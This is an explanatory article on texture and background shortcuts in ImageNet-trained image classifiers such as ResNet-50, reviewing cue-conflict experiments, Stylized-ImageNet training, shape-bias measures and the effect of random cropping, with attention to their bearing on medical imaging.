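# Texture and background shortcuts in ImageNet-trained classifiers, and what they mean for medical imaging

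## ImageNet pretraining and what counts as a shortcut

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one name from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn to connect pixels with names from labelled examples. Many learn from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs from the web. Networks trained on it reach high accuracy, but they don't always rely on the same features as people. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that four standard networks mostly classified objects by surface texture, while people mostly used shape. This matters in medicine because software developers routinely adapt ImageNet-trained networks to X-rays, scans and photographs of the retina.

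### The photographs and their labels

ImageNet appeared in 2009 with more than 3 million labelled images in over 5,000 categories, when the usual datasets held tens of thousands of images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Research on texture and background mostly uses a subset called ImageNet-1k, which the organisers of an annual recognition contest fixed in 2012. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) count 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with another 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The classes include animals, plants, foods, tools and some scenes, and 120 of them are dog breeds. The organisers added 90 of the breeds in 2012 to test whether algorithms could separate classes that look alike. Two terrier breeds can have much the same outline, so that much of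 the difference between them is in coat and markings.

The ImageNet team collected pictures by sending each class name to several image search engines, in English and in translation. Paid workers then saw the candidates next to a definition and voted on whether each one contained the object. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. But each photograph has only one label, which records that the object is somewhere in the picture, not which pixels show it or what makes it recognisable. An object takes up 35.8 percent of the image area on average, and the rest can show grass, sky, hands or furniture.

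### How ResNet-50 turns pixels into class scores

The standard network in this research is ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN) with 50 layers of adjustable weights. A CNN uses filters, which are small grids of weights. It lays each filter over every position in the image, multiplies each pixel under the filter by the weight on top of it, and adds up the results. The sum is large when that patch of the image resembles the pattern in the weights.

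ResNet-50 takes in a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in steps of two pixels, which gives a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. Later layers apply their filters to the output of earlier ones, so that they respond to combinations of patterns. The grid shrinks along the way, to 7 by 7, and the count of numbers at each position grows to 2,048. (Some links in the network carry a layer's input past the next few filters. He and colleagues call them "shortcut connections", a term unrelated to the shortcuts discussed further on.)

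The last two steps are simple enough to write down. Global average pooling takes the 49 positions of the final grid and averages them into a single list of 2,048 numbers. The final layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of that list. If $f_i$ stands for the numbers at position $i$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ for the weights and the constant of class $c$, then

$$\text{score}(c) = b_c + w_c \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} f_i = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} w_c \cdot f_i$$

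The right-hand side shows that a class score is an average of 49 local scores. The position of each local score does not matter at this stage, so swapping the scores from the top left corner with those from the bottom right leaves the average unchanged. A function called softmax then converts the 1,000 class scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Any information about an object's overall shape must therefore already be present in the numbers at single positions, which depends on how much of the image each position covers. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines the receptive field as the size of the input region that produces a given feature, and shows that each layer widens it by the layer's filter width minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all earlier layers. In ResNet-50, the first filter covers 7 pixels. The pooling step that follows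 is three positions wide, with positions two pixels apart, so it widens the field to 11 pixels. The next three-wide filter works on positions four pixels apart and widens the field to 19. By the last layer the field reaches 483 pixels, which matches the figure listed in the software library *receptive field*. This is more than twice the width of the input, so the architecture allows ResNet-50 to use the whole outline of a cat.

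However, the pixels inside the receptive field do not all have equal influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases their influence follows a bell curve, falling off so quickly from the centre that only a fraction of the field has much effect. Such a network can use global shape, but its structure favours nearby detail.

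### What supervised training rewards

Supervised pretraining means training a network on human-labelled images before adapting it to another task. He and colleagues started with random weights and trained on batches of 256 photographs, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. They did this for up to 600,000 batches, or about 120 passes through ImageNet-1k.

The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives an error of 0.01. The error depends only on this probability, so a network that gives "tabby cat" 0.99 because of the ears and back has the same error as one that does so because of the striped fur.

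Cross-entropy also provides less training signal for learning new features once a network classifies its training images confidently. For each photograph, the gradient on the correct class's score is proportional to one minus the probability the network already gives that class, so a photograph it confidently classifies by fur contributes almost nothing to learning the outline. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that the standard optimisation method itself favours simple functions.

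### Fine-tuning, and why medical imaging starts from ImageNet

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on a new, usually smaller, dataset. Developers commonly replace the network's final layer, which outputs 1,000 class scores, with one that outputs a score for each diagnosis, then continue training on medical images. The remaining layers, called the backbone, start from the weights learned on ImageNet photographs of things like dogs, tools and fruit. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) called this the de facto method in medical imaging and listed uses including chest X-rays, retinal photographs, skin cancer, early Alzheimer's disease and embryo grading.

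ImageNet's main attraction was its size. Medical datasets contain a few thousand to a couple of hundred thousand images, while networks like ResNet-50 have over 20 million weights and were designed for a million examples. ImageNet could supply the missing examples. In 2016, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* introduced it to medical imaging researchers as the largest of the standard datasets, with more than 1.2 million images.

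The effect of ImageNet pretraining on accuracy is less clear than its popularity suggests. Raghu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to detect diabetic eye disease, once from random weights and once from ImageNet weights. They compared the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With their full set of around 200,000 retinal photographs, pretraining raised the AUC from 96.4 to 96.7 percent. With only 5,000 photographs, it raised the AUC from 92.2 to 94.6, a gain that would matter in a clinic. When they trained a much smaller network of their own on the same 5,000 photographs, pretraining added just 0.3 points. Without pretraining, that network reached 93.6, higher than ResNet-50 without pretraining. On chest X-rays, pretraining gave slightly better results for some conditions and slightly worse results for others. ImageNet weights seem to help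 most when a large network is trained on a small dataset, which is common in medicine. They also shorten training.

Raghu and colleagues also found that useful reuse of ImageNet features was mostly confined to the lowest layers, which respond to edges and fine patterns. In large networks, these layers changed little during fine-tuning, so a diagnostic model can keep some of what its backbone learned from photographs. Similar AUCs do not show whether it also keeps a tendency to pick up the wrong cue, because AUC on ordinary test data is a poor way to detect that tendency.

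### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under changed conditions. In an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test, the test images come from the same source as the training images, typically through a random split of one collection. In an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, the experimenter has systematically changed something. A rule that fits the training images but fails the i.i.d. test reflects ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails the o.o.d. test, and the intended rule passes both.

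Their demonstration used drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A small, fully connected network learned to classify these images and new ones with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by location. Shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the original images equally well, so more images of that kind could not have distinguished between these rules.

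The same point holds in an example closer to ImageNet. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cow and camel pictures, with 95 percent of the cows on grass and 95 percent of the camels on sand. One classifier uses only the ground, and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. Another uses the animal's shape, and gets 8 percent of pictures wrong on either ground because the animal is partly hidden. The table shows how many of 1,000 test pictures each would classify correctly.

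| Classifier | i.i.d. test | o.o.d. test, ground assigned at random | o.o.d. test, ground swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the ground only | 950 | 500 | 50 |
| Uses the animal's shape | 920 | 920 | 920 |

A developer who saw only the first column would choose the classifier that has learned nothing about animals. A larger i.i.d. test set would make the developer more confident in that choice but would not improve it.

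Trained networks do behave like this when the cue is easy enough. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white 4-by-4-pixel patch to small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects, at a position that depended on the class. The networks were almost perfect on test images with the patch and much worse on images without it. The patch's position predicted the class every time, which few natural cues do, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

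An out-of-distribution test reveals only the shortcuts it was designed to detect. Randomising the ground would expose a rule based on grass, but not one based on, say, the colour cast of desert light. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that the "intended" rule is subjective. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what people want the classifier to do and on the conditions in which they will use it.

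### Texture and background as real evidence

So using texture or background is not always an error. A cat's fur is as much a part of the cat as its outline is. Cows usually stand on grass, so the background helps identify them, and people too recognise objects faster in the surroundings where they expect them.

Small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, altered ResNet-50 so that no feature could cover more than a small patch of the image. Their model, BagNet, scores each patch separately and averages the scores, ignoring how the patches fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among its five highest scores for 87.6 percent of images, compared with 92.9 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues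 tested in 2018. This result does not show whether ResNet-50 itself relies only on small patches.

Brendel and Bethge could also see which image patches most influenced each classification. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, these were often human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to pose with their catch. Fingers are a valid clue on ImageNet's own test images, but they become a shortcut when the goal is to recognise a tench in the water.

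### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

Researchers have measured cue use in three ways that are easy to confuse, but one photograph of a cat is enough to show how they differ.

A classifier's preference is the cue that determines its answer when two cues conflict. Geirhos and colleagues gave a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 had classified the original photograph as a tabby cat with 71.1 percent probability. It classified the altered one by its texture, giving 63.9 percent to Indian elephant, with no kind of cat among its top three answers.

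Reliance is the accuracy that a model loses when one cue is removed. To measure reliance on texture, an experimenter smooths away the fur in an ordinary picture of a cat while keeping the edges, checks whether the model still answers "cat", and repeats this over many pictures to calculate the loss of accuracy. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a model's reliance on a cue can differ from its preference for that cue when cues conflict, because a cue may determine the answer by being more conspicuous in that particular image. A network that answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin prefers texture, but it does not depend on texture if it still recognises the cat with smoothed fur.

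Sensitivity is how well a model recognises a cue shown alone, such as a cat's shape without its fur or a patch of fur without the shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, want it reported alongside preference, which is usually a ratio and so doesn't show how often the model recognises either cue. On images that combine two classes, a model that names the shape correctly 8 percent of the time and the texture 2 percent has the same ratio as one that scores 80 and 20 percent, although the first recognises hardly anything. The ratio can also make a model seem better at recognising shapes when it has only become worse at recognising textures. If its accuracy stays at 40 percent on shape but falls from 40 to 10 percent on texture, shape's share of its correct answers rises from 50 to 80 percent.

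## The 2019 experiment that set shape against texture

The cat with elephant skin came from a larger study that Geirhos and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019. The usual account of how a CNN recognises an object was then that early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. In the other account, surface texture matters more than overall shape. Both had some evidence, so the team tested them on people and on four ImageNet-trained networks: ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16.

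### Silhouettes and line drawings

The first tests removed cues from images. The researchers collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories were five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, clock, knife, bottle and keyboard). From each photograph they made a greyscale copy, a solid black silhouette and a line drawing made with an automatic edge detector. Another 48 pictures showed only texture: for animals, usually a patch of skin or fur, and for manufactured things, many copies of the same object, such as bottles side by side. The team kept only photographs and texture pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

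People and networks recognised almost all the photographs, in colour or greyscale, and almost all the textures. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on line drawings.

This fits the texture account, but also another explanation. The networks had learned from photographs, which have colour and shading, and line drawings have neither. Researchers call this change in image type a domain shift, and CNNs perform poorly under it. A network that used shape in photographs might still fail on a drawing because the drawing produces values unlike those from photographs, starting in the first layer. Low accuracy on silhouettes and drawings therefore could not show which cue the networks used in photographs.

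In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) independently tested networks on similar pictures. The networks recognised some silhouettes but could not classify outlines or glass figurines at all. The researchers also filled silhouettes with the surface of a different object. These have an advantage over plain silhouettes because they contain both cues, and each cue indicates a different object. Shape influenced the networks' answers somewhat for manufactured objects, and little or not at all for animals. Baker and colleagues suggested that the networks use local shape, such as the contour of a part, but not global shape.

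### Making the cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues wanted such a choice in images that looked more like photographs. They used style transfer, an algorithm that takes one picture for its content and another for its style and adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it resembles both. The algorithm measures resemblance with the features of a trained CNN. For content, it compares the features position by position, which keeps the contours where they were. For style, it compares how strongly each pair of filters responds together, averaged over the whole image. If $f_{i,j}$ is the response of filter $j$ at position $i$, and there are $N$ positions, the style of an image at one layer is the table of numbers

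$$G_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_{i,j}\, f_{i,k}$$

which mathematicians call a Gram matrix. Shuffling the positions leaves $G$ unchanged, so it records which patterns occur together but not where they are. This suits the team's definition of texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. A single bottle is not a texture in this sense, but a wall of bottles is.

The team had 160 photographs for content and 48 textures for style. Of the 7,680 possible combinations, they made 1,280 images, five for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, leaving 1,200 in which the two conflicted.

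### Testing people and networks

Participants looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds and then saw the image for 300 milliseconds (the appendix gives 200). A burst of visual noise followed, meant to cut short further processing in the brain, because the networks process an image in a single forward pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The experimenters asked them to choose the object they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

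The study included 97 people and 48,560 trials across nine experiments. Ten people took the main cue-conflict test, each seeing all 1,280 images in about 47 minutes.

The networks saw the same images. They choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers had to map their answers to the 16 categories, counting "tabby cat" as "cat", for instance. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this by adding up the probabilities of all the classes in each category. Because "dog" covers 110 ImageNet classes and "knife" only one, a network that spreads its probability thinly over many classes is more likely to end up with "dog".

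The table gives the results for the cases in which a person or network named either the shape or the texture correctly.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks chose texture more often than shape, though the size of the preference varied widely. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of them, came closest to an even split. Geirhos and colleagues also found similar preferences in four other networks trained on ImageNet and in one trained on a different image collection, Open Images.

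In a control experiment, ten other people were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still tended to choose the shape. When Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that this group had named the texture correctly on only 14.2 percent of images, where guessing would give 6.25 percent. People may prefer shape, but the 95.9 percent figure also reflects how hard it was for them to recognise the textures in these images at this speed.

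In another control, 32 people and the same networks classified silhouettes filled with another object's texture, similar to the images Baker and colleagues used. People again favoured shape. The networks favoured texture less strongly than in the main test, which suggests that the strength of their preference depends partly on how the images are made. Burgert and colleagues later objected that the transferred textures also carry colour and bits of contour, and that the silhouette-like icons may have steered people towards shape.

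### The shape-bias score

Later researchers usually reduce the cue-conflict test to a single number, the shape bias. If $n_s$ is the number of images on which a model names the shape and $n_t$ the number on which it names the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

The percentages in the first column of the table are shape biases. A model below 50 percent is texture-biased, and one above 50 percent is shape-biased.

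Hermann and colleagues also published the two percentages behind the score. Their own ResNet-50 named the shape on 11.7 percent of the 1,200 images (about 140) and the texture on 48.4 percent (about 581), so its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5 percent. The score excludes the remaining images, about 479 or 40 percent, on which the network named some third category.

The network named the texture in just under half of the images, not in the 80.5 percent that a shape bias of 19.5 percent might suggest. It also used some shape information, though it named the texture more often than the shape. When it did not name the texture, it named the shape 23 percent of the time, whereas a random choice among the other 15 categories would have been right about 7 percent of the time.

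Geirhos and colleagues noted that people, too, found a substantial fraction of the images hard to recognise. Style transfer between randomly paired pictures doesn't always produce two clear cues.

### What BagNets can do with small patches

A preference for texture would be less surprising if texture and other local detail were enough for ImageNet classification. This can be tested with BagNets, the patch-based networks of Brendel and Bethge. They are ResNet-50s in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 filters. The 1×1 filters do not widen the receptive field, which is therefore limited to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version.

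Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Stylized-ImageNet, a version they made by repainting every photograph in the style of a random painting. They tested each network on the dataset it was trained on. The numbers are top-5 accuracies, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest scores.

| Network | Largest patch | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
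|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A patch of 9 by 9 pixels covers less than 0.2 percent of the image, but averaging the evidence from such patches puts the right class among the top five out of 1,000 for 70 percent of photographs. On repainted photographs, the accuracy of this method nearly collapses, while the ordinary ResNet-50 loses only 14 points. Repainting evidently removes most of the useful information in small patches but leaves much of what a classifier can use when it sees larger areas of the image.

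The table shows that local evidence would suffice for much of ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks rely on it as BagNets do. Brendel and Bethge looked for more direct evidence that they do. A BagNet scores each patch separately and adds up the results, so five loose wheels would count as more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle. For the same reason, covering several distant patches at once should change the score by the sum of the changes from covering them one at a time. VGG-16 came close to this rule for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Its accuracy was also 79.4 percent on images scrambled into texture, compared with 90.1 percent on the originals.

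Deeper networks followed the rule less closely, and covering small patches impaired them less, which suggests that they use relations over a larger area. The scrambling method does not work with ResNets, so there is no comparable figure for ResNet-50. The evidence for a purely local strategy is much stronger for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50, which most later studies use.

Local evidence can also consist of small shapes rather than texture. The patches that counted most for BagNets included flamingo beaks, typewriter keys and the place where a groom's suit meets his neck. A network could depend heavily on such shapes and ignore the object's overall outline without classifying by texture.

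### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

If a network can succeed on ImageNet with texture, a dataset in which texture is useless might force it to learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet for this purpose, repainting each ImageNet photograph once in a style taken from a collection of 79,434 paintings. A lemur kept its contours but might have the brushwork of a seascape. The paintings had nothing to do with the classes, so the brushwork gave no clue to the label. The style-transfer method was faster than the one used for the cue-conflict images. It shifts and rescales each filter's responses so that their average and spread match those of the painting. Because the two methods differ, a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test merely by getting used to the algorithm used on its training images.

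Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 percent and brought it close to the human level in many categories. The architecture had not changed, so the design of ResNet-50 does not prevent it from classifying mostly by shape.

The features learned from repainted photographs also worked on ordinary ones, with a top-5 accuracy of 82.6 percent. A network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4 percent on repainted ones. The 82.6 percent looks better than it is, however, because the stylized network had already learned from ordinary photographs. According to the appendix, the researchers started their networks from ImageNet weights because this gave better results.

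The team then compared four ways of training ResNet-50. Besides ImageNet accuracy, they measured object detection, in which a program draws a box around each object and names it. The last column shows the error (lower is better) on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (first answer) | Detection score | Corruption error |
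|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on the two datasets together improved detection by more than three points and lowered the corruption error by more than seven. Further training on ordinary photographs raised ImageNet accuracy to 0.6 points above the standard network's but erased about 60 percent of the gain in robustness. The final network started from weights already trained on ImageNet, and was then trained for 45 passes through the doubled dataset and 60 more through ImageNet. Its higher accuracy could come from this extra training as easily as from better use of shape.

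The second row weakens the idea that shape is what helps. That network had an 81 percent shape bias, but it was no better at detection than the standard network and slightly worse on ImageNet-C. Its results varied widely with the kind of damage. The error for Gaussian noise, a random speckle, fell from 79.8 to 71.2, but the error rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for out-of-focus blur and from 56.6 to 79.0 for changes in brightness. On another set of distortions, which included noise, low contrast and filtering, the same network beat the standard one on almost everything except blur, and sometimes came close to human performance.

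### Does shape bias cause the robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to the network's use of shape. They argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb an object's texture but leave its outline much the same. However, training on repainted photographs both makes texture useless for classification and shows the network far more varied images. Either could make a network more robust, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

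Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested whether shape bias causes robustness by training networks on edge maps, which are white-on-black line drawings of the training photographs. Edge maps remove texture, as repainting does, but add no variety of style. If shape bias were the cause, they should also improve robustness. Most of the experiments used 20 ImageNet classes and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. After the first round of training, each network was also trained on ordinary photographs, so that all had about 87 percent accuracy on undamaged images.

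The table shows how the networks classified 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those results, and the networks' average accuracy on damaged photographs.

| Images added in training | Named shape | Named texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
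| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps raised shape bias from 22 to 75 percent, but accuracy on damaged images fell. The most robust network in the table had the lowest shape bias of the four trained with added images. The robust networks were all trained on repainted images, and those used for the best two still contained much of the original photograph. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that variety of style produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

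They say that edge-map training gives a stronger shape bias than repainting. This is true of the number of shapes named (46 against 34) but not of the usual ratio (75 against 94 percent). With only 100 images, small differences in either measure mean little. Their conclusion does not depend on that ranking, because shape bias rose by 53 points with no gain in robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the original explanation. They report that the finding extends to 200 classes and to larger networks, including ResNet-50.

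They also froze all the filters in a trained network and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' responses. Retraining on repainted photographs raised the network's shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400 images. Retraining on blurred photographs raised its accuracy under blur from 43 to 77 percent. The standard network apparently already had usable features for both tasks but gave them little weight.

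The same ambiguity affects newer ways of raising shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a shape bias of 0.90 to 0.94, within the human range, for networks trained on images that imitate how human sight develops. The title also describes the networks' vision as robust. But the method, like repainting, changes the training images, so the robustness may not come from the shape bias.

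Another approach is to test whether shape bias and robustness rise together across many training methods. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each with one of 39 kinds of altered images. Networks with more shape bias usually did better on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, and worse on noise and blur. The link with style is partly circular, because the style tests include the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, likewise found that shape is not always the better cue when conditions change.

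In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) report the broadest comparison with a single architecture. They ran the same tests on 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. Higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, almost without exception. For most of the networks, shape bias had no significant correlation with robustness to damaged images and only a moderate one with accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar pictures.

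Networks that had gone through adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes calculated to cause errors, behaved differently. Those with a shape bias of about 50 percent did best on sketches and paintings and against further attacks of this kind, and those with more or less did worse. However, these networks were all trained in nearly the same way and differed mainly in how large the changes were, so the size of the changes could explain the pattern as well as shape bias could. The study is correlational, so it cannot rule out that shape helps in combination with something else, but it does show that shape bias is a poor guide to which ResNet-50 will be most robust.

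The link between shape bias and robustness looks stronger across different architectures. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, tested 43 classifiers, including CNNs, vision transformers (which cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other) and models trained on captioned images. Ranking the models by cue-conflict shape bias gave a fairly similar order to ranking them by robustness to damaged images, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical order. But the models differ in design, size and training data, and any of these differences could raise both shape bias and robustness. For this reason, Gavrikov and Keuper kept to one architecture, and many of the correlations in earlier studies then disappeared.

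Heinert and colleagues also found a better predictor of robustness. They made two versions of each test image, one with the texture smoothed away between the edges, and one cut into 32 irregular cells, each filled with a random piece of the same image. A model's average accuracy on the two versions, divided by its accuracy on the originals, had a correlation of 0.95 with robustness. Some correlation is expected, since smoothing and shuffling also damage the image. Still, the score weights recognising texture without shape and recognising shape without texture equally, and it ranked the models better than shape bias did.

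## What in the training produces the texture bias

ResNet-50 can learn to classify mostly by shape, as it did when trained on repainted photographs. Researchers disagree about why it usually relies on texture instead. Hermann and colleagues attribute most of this reliance to the training images and how developers crop them. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, attributes it to the architecture and argues that more data or altered images will not remove it. The dispute matters in practice because changing the training images is much easier than designing a new kind of network.

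### Learning shape from Navon figures

Hermann and colleagues used Navon figures to test whether CNNs have an inherent difficulty with global shape. If they do, they should struggle when the labels require it. Navon figures, introduced by the psychologist David Navon in the 1970s, are large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small ones as the texture. Since both come from the same alphabet and differ only in scale, neither has an advantage in principle.

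The researchers drew every pair of different letters at five positions, which gives 26 × 25 × 5 = 3,250 images, and tilted the letters by up to 45 degrees. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these figures instead of ImageNet. In the shape task the label was the large letter, and in the texture task it was the small one. For the shape task they held out all figures built from three of the small letters, so a network had to recognise, for example, a large H made of small letters it had not seen in training. For the texture task they held out three of the large letters in the same way.

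Both networks learned the shape labels at least as accurately as the texture labels. AlexNet also needed fewer examples and less training to learn shape. The networks could learn shape labels on the cue-conflict images too, but the comparison with texture is less reliable there because nobody knows how accurately a perfect classifier could recognise either cue.

BagNet-17, whose features cover only 17 by 17 pixels, did worse on shape than on texture, which suggests that the shape task requires information from a wide area. It also means that an architecture can produce a texture preference if it is restrictive enough, though AlexNet and ResNet-50 apparently are not.

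Navon figures look nothing like photographs, and in the shape task the small letters are almost useless for predicting the label. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both the fur and the outline indicate the correct label. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn shape, but it doesn't show what a network learns when it can predict the label without shape.

### How random crops hide the outline

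Each time standard ImageNet training uses a photograph, the program cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8 and 100 percent of its area and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network rarely receives the whole photograph. Developers do this to get more variety from the same photographs. Each crop keeps the full photograph's label, regardless of what the crop contains.

Every area in that range is equally likely, so the average crop covers 54 percent of the photograph, and 46 percent of crops cover less than half. The smallest square crop of a square photograph is 28 percent as wide as the photograph. If a cat fills a third of the picture, a small crop can fall entirely inside the cat and show fur with no outline, and the next crop of the same picture might show one ear and part of a sofa. The visible outline changes from crop to crop, but almost any part of the cat has fur, so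 fur becomes the more dependable cue for "tabby cat", even if the outline would be just as good in the full photograph.

Hermann and colleagues measured the effect by training four networks with random crops and again with centre crops, which always take the middle of the image.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
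|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Shape bias rose in all four networks. With centre crops, ResNet-50 classified 16.3 percent of the cue-conflict images by shape, up from 11.7 percent, and 41.1 percent by texture, down from 48.4 percent.

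The networks trained on centre crops were also less accurate, but learning less about texture does not explain the higher shape bias of Inception-ResNet v2, a larger and more accurate CNN. Its predictions matched the texture about as often with either kind of crop (50.2 and 51.2 percent), but matched the shape more often with centre crops at every stage of training. When the researchers raised the minimum size of the random crops in steps from 8 to 64 percent of the image, shape bias rose and ImageNet accuracy fell.

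Cropping is only part of the explanation, since all four networks were still biased towards texture with centre crops. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the labels contribute too, because they require a network to distinguish many dog breeds with similar outlines. But the labels can't be the whole cause either, since networks that they trained without labels also classified images by texture more often than by shape.

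### Colour, blur and noise

Most ImageNet photographs show well-lit scenes, whereas people learn to see in dim rooms, fog and coloured light. Hermann and colleagues suspected that more varied images would encourage the use of shape. They altered a random half of the training images and retrained ResNet-50. Colour distortion alone raised the shape bias from 19.5 to 25.8 percent, blur to 25.2 percent and random noise to 30.7 percent. Rotating images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees left it almost unchanged, at 19.4 percent. This is consistent with the bias depending on how reliable surface detail is in training, since blur and noise damage fine detail more than outlines, and rotation damages neither.

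The researchers then combined the changes. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Training | Named shape | Named texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
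| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations to 75% of images instead of 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

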